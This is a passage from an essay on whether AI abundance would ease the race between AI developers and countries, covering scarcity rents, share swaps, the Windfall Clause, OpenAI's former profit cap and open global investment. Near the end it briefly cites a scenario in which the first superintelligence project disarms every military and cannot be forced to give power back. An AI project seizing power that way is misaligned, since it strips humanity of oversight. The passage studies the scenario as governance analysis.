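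Attention is limited too, because the day has 24 hours however much AI produces. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) argues that when anyone can generate the same offer, the scarce thing is the channel where customers look, or the assistant that filters their options. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell such assistants. As other products became cheaper, each company could have more reason to compete for users, because the one with the most popular assistant would influence what people bought from everyone else.

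### Growth can make rivals more afraid

Security also depends on relative strength. If the United States and China both became a thousand times richer, that alone would not make either safer from the other.

Countries are also unlikely to grow at the same rate. In Korinek's scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year once AI can do all human work, compared with about 2% if automation continues much as before. If two countries started with equal economies and one grew at 18% while the other grew at 2%, the first economy would be about 55% larger after three years and more than four times as large after ten. A government that expected such a gap might feel that it had to act quickly.

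Rendall and colleagues accept that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, but point out that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth, and the shifts in power that follow, as a cause of war. Growth could therefore make cooperation harder to achieve, even while increasing its rewards.

Drexler answers that AI could help countries build defences that are useless for attack. A rich country could then be much stronger than its neighbour without threatening it. He claims that this kind of stability is possible despite unequal resources, but leaves the detailed case for further work. His argument about resources depends heavily on that claim, because a government that feared conquest would have a strong reason to race no matter how much wealth it was promised.

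### What stays scarce

Korinek doubts that AI will end scarcity as economists define it, where a good is scarce if its price is above zero. Chips and robots may become very cheap, but people will still have to choose how to use them. And if the price of computers falls relative to that of land, land becomes relatively more expensive.

He separates things that an automated economy could make more of from things it couldn't. An Nvidia Blackwell GB200 chip cost around $60,000 in 2024, when he was writing, but he was certain that the same computing power would be much cheaper within a few years. Land would stay scarce because space on Earth is limited. Energy and raw materials fall in between, since better technology would gradually give people access to more of both. Original works of art remain scarce however good the copies are, and patents and copyright create scarcity by law.

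In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song (2026) argues that owners of fixed assets will collect ever larger scarcity rents only if people end up spending less in total on the goods that AI makes cheap. Scarcity rents are income that owners receive because nobody can readily expand the supply of their assets.

In Song's model, people use an automated good, a fixed asset such as land, and a basic resource that also serves as money. Producers turn the basic resource into the automated good at a cost of q per unit, and AI lowers q. The preprint was written with extensive help from AI, and it says humans still have to check its proofs by hand before submission. The main result is short enough to check here, though.

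Each person divides their money so that the last unit spent on land adds as much well-being as the last unit spent on the basic resource. Song assumes that people value both logarithmically, with weight β on land and γ on the basic resource. If someone rents an amount s of land at price p and consumes z of the basic resource, then

β/(ps) = γ/z, so ps = (β/γ)z.

If everyone has the same β and γ, adding up these equations shows that total land rent is β/γ times the total amount of the basic resource that people consume directly. The economy has M units of the basic resource. Making X automated goods uses qX of them and leaves M − qX for people to consume. With S as the total amount of land,

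pS = (β/γ)(M − qX).

This is Song's identity, and it is correct on these assumptions. Land rent rises when qX, the total spent on automated goods, falls. A lower price q doesn't guarantee that rent rises, because people may buy so much more that total spending doesn't fall.

For example, let M be 100 and let β equal γ. People first buy 60 automated goods at a price of 1, and then AI cuts the price to 0.1:

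| | Goods bought | Total spending on them | Total land rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| After, if demand doubles | 120 | 12 | 88 |
| After, if demand rises tenfold | 600 | 60 | 40 |
| After, if demand rises more than thirteenfold | 800 | 80 | 20 |

Which row applies depends on how quickly people tire of the automated good. Let its marginal utility be c/x^ρ, where x is the amount a person has and a higher ρ means that extra units lose value faster. If everyone is identical, each person's rent payments and receipts cancel out, and a person with m units of the basic resource divides them so that

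m = qx × (1 + (γ/c)x^(ρ−1)).

As goods become cheaper, x rises. If ρ is above 1, the expression in brackets also rises, so spending qx must fall and land rent goes up. Land rent stays the same if ρ is 1 and falls if ρ is below 1. Song's simulations match this, with the price of the fixed good rising by 7.1 when ρ is 1.8, staying the same when it is 1 and falling by 3.7 when it is 0.6.

This complicates the argument from abundance, because ρ measures the same thing as the relative risk aversion that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite. If ρ were 1.4 for automated goods as well as for wealth in general, people would be quite content with a modest share of those goods, and so would spend more of their money competing for land, which AI can't multiply.

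Ownership then becomes more important. In Song's model, once spending on automated goods has settled, the share of land a person gets to use is a weighted average of their share of other purchasing power and their share of land ownership. If β equals γ, someone with 10% of other purchasing power and 50% of the land would use 30% of the land. Anyone who expected land rents to rise would have a reason to buy land before the new wealth arrived.

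Song's model is simpler than a real economy. It has only one fixed asset, nobody can build upwards or move somewhere cheaper, and the automated good, unlike software, can serve only one person at a time. Song tests the theory only on invented data. The model is useful mainly because it replaces the vague question of whether AI will end scarcity with a question about something economists could measure, total spending.

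### Will computing power stay valuable?

Developers compete hardest for computing power, so it matters whether owning it would still pay in an abundant economy. Song considers two cases.

In the first case, chips are one of several inputs and earn a fixed fraction of what customers spend on the automated good. If customers want a fixed amount of that good and better technology makes it cheaper to produce, their spending shrinks towards zero, and so do the chips' earnings. In Song's simulation, chip rent falls from 64 to almost nothing, although the number of chips never changes.

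In the second case, customers want more output than the chips can produce. They bid the price above the cost of production, and the chips' owners keep the difference. In the simulation, chip rent rises from 446 to 607. Computing power therefore keeps earning rent only while capacity falls short of demand.

Computing capacity seems too small at present, judging by how much technology companies are spending to expand it. But part of the demand comes from the race among developers, since each can always use more chips to train a model that beats its rivals' latest. An agreement to pace development would reduce that part of the demand. Chip owners might then earn less, which would give them a reason to oppose the agreement even if it made everyone else better off.

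### The race comes first

Developers are competing before this abundance exists. Anthropic has to pay for its computing with money it can raise or earn in the next few years, and its shareholders expect a return on a company that went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Neither the company nor its shareholders can wait for an economy that might be a thousand times larger in 2045.

Drexler's argument also assumes that decision-makers face a single choice about the whole expansion. He acknowledges that a series of small decisions would be different. For example, a thousandfold expansion could arrive as about 17 successive expansions of 50%. If a company judged each one separately, from an equal start, the first row of the earlier table would apply every time, and grabbing 90% would be worth a 59% risk. Companies that plan one model or one financial year at a time are closer to this than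 to Drexler's single choice.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe another benefit of wealth that may come too late. As societies get richer, they tend to spend a greater share of their income on safety, and people become more willing to pay for a longer life. If AI made people rich before it became dangerous, they would probably handle the danger more carefully. A race makes that order less likely, because developers build more dangerous systems before the economy has benefited from earlier ones.

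The argument can also persuade only people who expect abundance. Drexler thought in 2018 that governments wouldn't take such forecasts seriously until events forced them to. He wanted researchers and unofficial diplomats to draft agreements in advance, so that governments would then have a better option than an arms race. This seems sensible, but belief in rapid growth can also encourage rivalry. A president convinced that AI will multiply the economy a thousandfold will probably find it easier to believe that the winner could dominate everyone else.

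### Would the winner share?

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that shared abundance isn't guaranteed, since a few people could end up with most of the gains. A country or company that gives up its chance of winning therefore has to trust the winner to share the gains later.

In the worked example, cooperation was worth 12.5 because the country was sure of getting its half. If it might get nothing instead, it should still cooperate as long as its chance of getting its half is above 58%, since 0.58 × 12.5 ≈ 7.2, the value of racing. A country that valued wealth proportionally would already prefer to race, and any doubt about getting its half would make cooperation even less attractive.

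Abundance does make a promise to share somewhat easier to believe. On the logarithmic scale, a winner that owned all million units would lose less than 1% of its well-being by giving away a tenth of them, and the recipient would get 100,000 units. Korinek similarly argues that a small part of the growing output would be enough to compensate workers whose wages collapse after automation, although he expects political obstacles. Sharing takes little from a winner who cares mainly about living well, but one who wants power may be reluctant to share because a rival with 100,000 units could use them to compete again.

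People owed a share may also have little power to insist on it. In Korinek's main scenario for AGI, wages collapse before automation is complete. By then, workers who could once have gone on strike would be easy to replace. A country that had let its rival build superintelligence first could have similarly little power to claim its share.

MacAskill and Moorhouse hope AI will provide better ways to monitor treaties and make binding commitments. But those tools may arrive only after the race is decided. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion. The worked example suggests one reason. Even a country that valued wealth proportionally would accept a guaranteed half while its chance of winning was below 59%, but it would refuse the same deal once it was clearly ahead.

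## How could the gains be shared?

An agreement to share the gains, made while each side still thinks it might lose, would work like insurance. Each side would give up part of its gains if it won in return for part of its rival's gains if it lost. This leaves each with more if it loses, which gives it less reason to take risks to avoid losing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists benefit sharing between companies as a possible way to weaken winner-takes-all competition, but only as a topic for research.

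### Two developers swap shares

Suppose two developers, A and B, are equally likely to win a prize worth V, and the loser gets nothing. Before anyone wins, the owners of each company give a fraction x of their shares to the owners of the other. If A wins, A's original owners get (1 − x)V and B's get xV. The gap between winning and losing is

(1 − x)V − xV = (1 − 2x)V.

At x = 0.25, the winner gets 0.75V and the loser 0.25V, so the gap is half of what it would be without sharing. At x = 0.5, both get 0.5V, so neither side minds who wins.

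Now suppose A could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60% by skipping some tests, at the risk of a disaster that would leave both sides with nothing. Without a swap, skipping the tests is worthwhile for A if the chance of disaster is below about 17%, because 0.83 × 0.6 ≈ 0.5. With x = 0.25, A expects 0.5V if it is careful and 0.55V if it skips the tests and no disaster happens, so skipping them is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 9%.

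The swap narrows the gap between winning and losing by less if the companies hold each other's shares themselves, because A then owns part of a company that owns part of A. If the winner is worth W and the loser L, then W = V + xL and L = xW, so W = V/(1 − x²). Outside shareholders own 1 − x of each company, so they get V/(1 + x) if their company wins and xV/(1 + x) if it loses. At x = 0.25, the gap is 0.6V instead of 0.5V.

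*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how much a smaller prize could reduce the risk of catastrophe. It models three labs racing through the period in which AI takes over AI research. In the main scenario, half of the industry's eventual value is a prize for one lab, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the prize is a quarter of the industry's value, the share of computing power each lab devotes to research falls from 50% to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%.

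Gan doesn't discuss share swaps. But in the same equations, if each lab gave a sixth of its shares to each of its two rivals, the reward for getting ahead would halve, so the effect should be about the same. If each lab's owners held a third of all three labs, they would want the pace that was best for the three together. Gan puts the risk at that pace at 6%. These figures are illustrative, since Gan borrows the 75% from the AI Futures Project. In a version that starts from 25%, the prize accounts for less of the danger, so sharing it should help less.

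### What the formula leaves out

Besides money, the winner gets control and prestige, which it can't share. If K is their value to the winner, the gap is (1 − 2x)V + K. If K is half of V, a swap of 25% reduces the gap from 1.5V to V, a cut of a third instead of the half it would be without K. The swap would barely change the incentives of founders who mainly want to be first.

Sharing also weakens good incentives. A company that keeps only 75% of what it earns has less reason to make a better product, and two companies that own much of each other have less reason to keep prices down. Competition law restricts such ties partly for that reason. The swap doesn't protect outsiders either, because the owners still ignore harm to other people. A third developer that didn't take part would have as much to gain from racing as before.

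A share swap also doesn't help when the companies would rather race together than slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with the values used earlier (α = 2 and β = 1), two evenly matched firms that each owned a third of the other would no longer lose from the other's progress. But the swap doesn't change what they get in total from racing together or slowing down together, so if the danger is low enough for both to prefer racing, they will still race.

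### The main schemes

Most proposals would give some of the gains to people outside the industry instead of to a rival.

| Scheme | When it pays | How much | Who receives it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share swap | When either company gains value | The fraction swapped | The rival's owners | Company law |
| Windfall Clause | When annual profit passes 0.1% of world output | 1% of further profit, rising in steps to 50% | Causes that benefit humanity broadly | A contract |
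| OpenAI's former profit cap | When investors reach a fixed multiple of their money | Everything above that | OpenAI's non-profit | The company's own agreements |
| Open global investment | When the company gains value or pays dividends | In proportion to shares held | Anyone who buys shares, including foreign governments | Property law and investors' influence |
| Public stake | The same | In proportion to the stake | Citizens, through a government or fund | Property law and politics |
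| Guaranteed access | Once a country joins an agreement | An agreed amount of computing or AI services | Other countries | A treaty |

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. The rates work like income tax bands. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% above that.

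In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes 1% on about $2.4 trillion of that profit and 20% on about $2.3 trillion, for a total of $488 billion, or a little under 10% of its profit. World output is now around $120 trillion, so a company that signed today would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of annual profit, which is more than Anthropic's annualised revenue.

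The money could pay for retraining, or support people who lose their jobs to automation. O'Keefe and colleagues list qualities they want in whoever distributes it, such as accountability and legitimacy, but don't choose an organisation. They think American company law would let directors sign such a pledge, because courts judge a donation by its expected cost when it is promised, and a windfall is unlikely. That argument gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely, and investors who valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion presumably expect very large profits.

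O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the profits might be better overall than their clause. But the clause needs only the companies' consent, and it could send money abroad, which national taxes mostly don't. They worry that a company could use clever accounting to avoid paying, or simply refuse.

### What became of OpenAI's profit cap

In 2019, OpenAI adopted a stronger limit, capping its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could get back no more than $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company.

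OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns in its October 2025 restructuring, while it was still losing money. Investors now hold ordinary shares. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI dropped the cap partly because it had more rivals. Altman had said in May 2025 that a cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

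Whether the public lost by the change depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose the investors' caps added up to C. Under the old rules, the non-profit would have received everything above C, whereas its 26% stake now gives it 26% of the total. The old rules would give it more only if the total exceeded C/0.74, or about 1.35C. The non-profit therefore does better under the new rules if OpenAI is moderately successful, and worse if OpenAI makes the sort of fortune the cap was meant for.

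### Letting everyone invest

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies build AGI under government safety rules and sell shares to investors worldwide, including rival governments, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country. Some shares could carry extra votes, and the company might sell those only to citizens of countries that had accepted a common framework for responsible AI.

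Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he isn't highly confident in it. Anthropic's stock market listing has brought the status quo somewhat closer to the model.

Foreign shareholders would need protection from the American government, which might seize a very profitable AI company or tax away its profits. Bostrom suggests prohibiting this through laws and treaties, and placing some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the US government broke its commitments. He also expects rich and powerful shareholders in many countries to defend their own property.

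If Chinese investors owned 20% of an American company that won the race, China would get 0.2V by losing and V by winning with its own company. The gap would be 0.8V, which is only a modest reduction. Bostrom agrees that foreign stakes aren't enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects. He thinks the stakes might reduce the urgency a little, and could be enough to persuade rivals to stop if racing became obviously very dangerous.

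Bostrom also defends open investment as fair compared with an American government project. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, he puts world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96. Both are extremely unequal, though, and open investment would give nothing directly to people with no savings. Bostrom hopes that governments and charities would buy shares for them.

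### Public stakes and access for other countries

A government could own the shares itself. In August 2025, the US government bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely with grants it had already promised the company. The income could then be shared with citizens. Since 1982, Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on its oil revenue.

If wages collapse, as in Korinek's scenario, people would need another way to get a share of what machines produce, which is one reason for governments to own shares in AI companies. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds that AI companies owe part of their success to centuries of human writing and art, which they used as training data. But a government with large holdings in OpenAI and Anthropic would lose money if its own safety rules slowed them down.

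Dividends may also matter less to a country than access to the technology. Bostrom acknowledges that the United States might refuse for security reasons to export its best AI, even to countries whose citizens own shares in it. Those countries would then be richer but still dependent, so they might build their own systems anyway.

Guaranteed access would address this more directly. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promised countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues suggested an international partnership to acquire advanced AI systems and make them available to countries that would otherwise go without. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* models its proposal on Intelsat, the consortium through which many countries jointly owned communications satellites from the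 1960s. Member countries would vote in proportion to their investment.

What a country receives affects safety. A government with its own chips could use them to train a competing model, which it mostly couldn't do with AI services provided over the internet. But the supplier can cut off a service at any time, and the US administration showed in the summer of 2026 that it could make Anthropic suspend models. Data centres on a country's own territory would give it more leverage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, mainly to prevent any one group from gaining too much power.

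### Have existing stakes softened the rivalry?

Several companies already own parts of competing developers. Court documents showed in early 2025 that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights or a board seat. Google has since committed far more money to the company. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, and a month later it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. At the same time, Nvidia, which had already invested in OpenAI and xAI, agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

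These stakes aren't swaps, since Google owns part of Anthropic but Anthropic doesn't own part of Google. OpenAI and Anthropic don't own any of each other. A one-way stake of 14% reduces the gap between winning and losing by only 14% for each side. Microsoft and Nvidia can profit whether OpenAI or Anthropic wins, but that doesn't change what OpenAI's managers and staff gain by winning.

There is clearer evidence that cloud companies' stakes in AI developers have financed the rivalry. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported that OpenAI, backed by Microsoft, and Anthropic, backed by Amazon and Google, had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud computing. When Microsoft invested in Anthropic, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. These investments paid for the computing needed to build more powerful models. Suppliers that sell to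 every competitor may prefer a fierce race, since it increases demand for their chips and data centres.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the stakes made any developer more careful, and research on other industries doesn't answer the question. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu reported in 2018 that American air fares were 3–7% higher where the same investment funds owned competing airlines. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone later reanalysed the data and found no such effect, and neither team studied safety.

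### Shares for rivals or shares for the public?

A scheme for sharing the gains can benefit the public without slowing the race. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a donation pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' model and found that the pledge's effect on safety depends on how much the developers value the recipients. If the developers don't care about the recipients, the winner keeps less but the loser is no better off, so the trade-off between winning and safety stays the same.

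The earlier example of two bitter rivals, in which the leader is 0.3 ahead and everyone knows it, gives these results:

| What the winner gives away | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Half, to causes the developers don't value | 70% |
| Half, to causes they value half as much as their own gains | 55% |
| Half, to causes they value as much as their own gains | 40% |
| A quarter, to the rival | 55% |

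Giving a quarter of the gains to the rival improves safety as much as giving half to a cause that the developers value only moderately. The rates that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed would improve safety very little. In their 2060 example, the company gives away just under 10% of its profit, which would reduce the chance of disaster only from 70% to 67%, even if the developers valued the recipients as much as themselves.

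The same problem arises between countries. To slow the race, the United States would have to offer a share to China, which can build advanced AI itself. Fairness would be a reason to offer shares to countries such as Bangladesh and Malawi, which can't. An agreement could include both, but a larger share for China would leave less for the poorer countries, and voters might not see why payments should go to the most dangerous countries.

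### Promising money that doesn't exist yet

Companies can most easily promise to share their winnings when none of them expects to have to pay. Once a company has won, it only loses by keeping the promise, and its rivals can foresee this. If they put the chance that the winner will honour a share swap at h, the gap between winning and losing is (1 − 2hx)V. With x = 0.25 and h = 0.5, the gap falls by a quarter, instead of the half it would fall by if the promise were certain to be kept.

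Bova and colleagues are more optimistic. In their model, companies usually still prefer to keep a pledge after they learn who is ahead, because it makes the rest of the race safer. They also suggest that a pledge take effect only if every competitor signs, so that nobody is bound alone. But a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe without the pledge gains nothing from it. The model also assumes that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues separately acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

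Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate nearly the whole economy and disarm every other military without bloodshed. The project could choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to. Its shareholders would therefore have little more than its promise to pay them.

If the winner is merely very rich, the form of the commitment matters more. Taking back shares that a company has already handed over is harder than failing to make a donation, and the new owners could sue. OpenAI's cap was easier to undo, because investors who wanted it gone needed agreement only from the company, its non-profit and two attorneys general.

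Strong property rights have a drawback, however. Bostrom wants governments to promise not to impose confiscatory taxes on AGI companies, since foreign investors would otherwise doubt that they could keep their share. If AI made those companies as rich as he imagines, a government that kept this promise would have trouble raising money from them for citizens who owned no shares.
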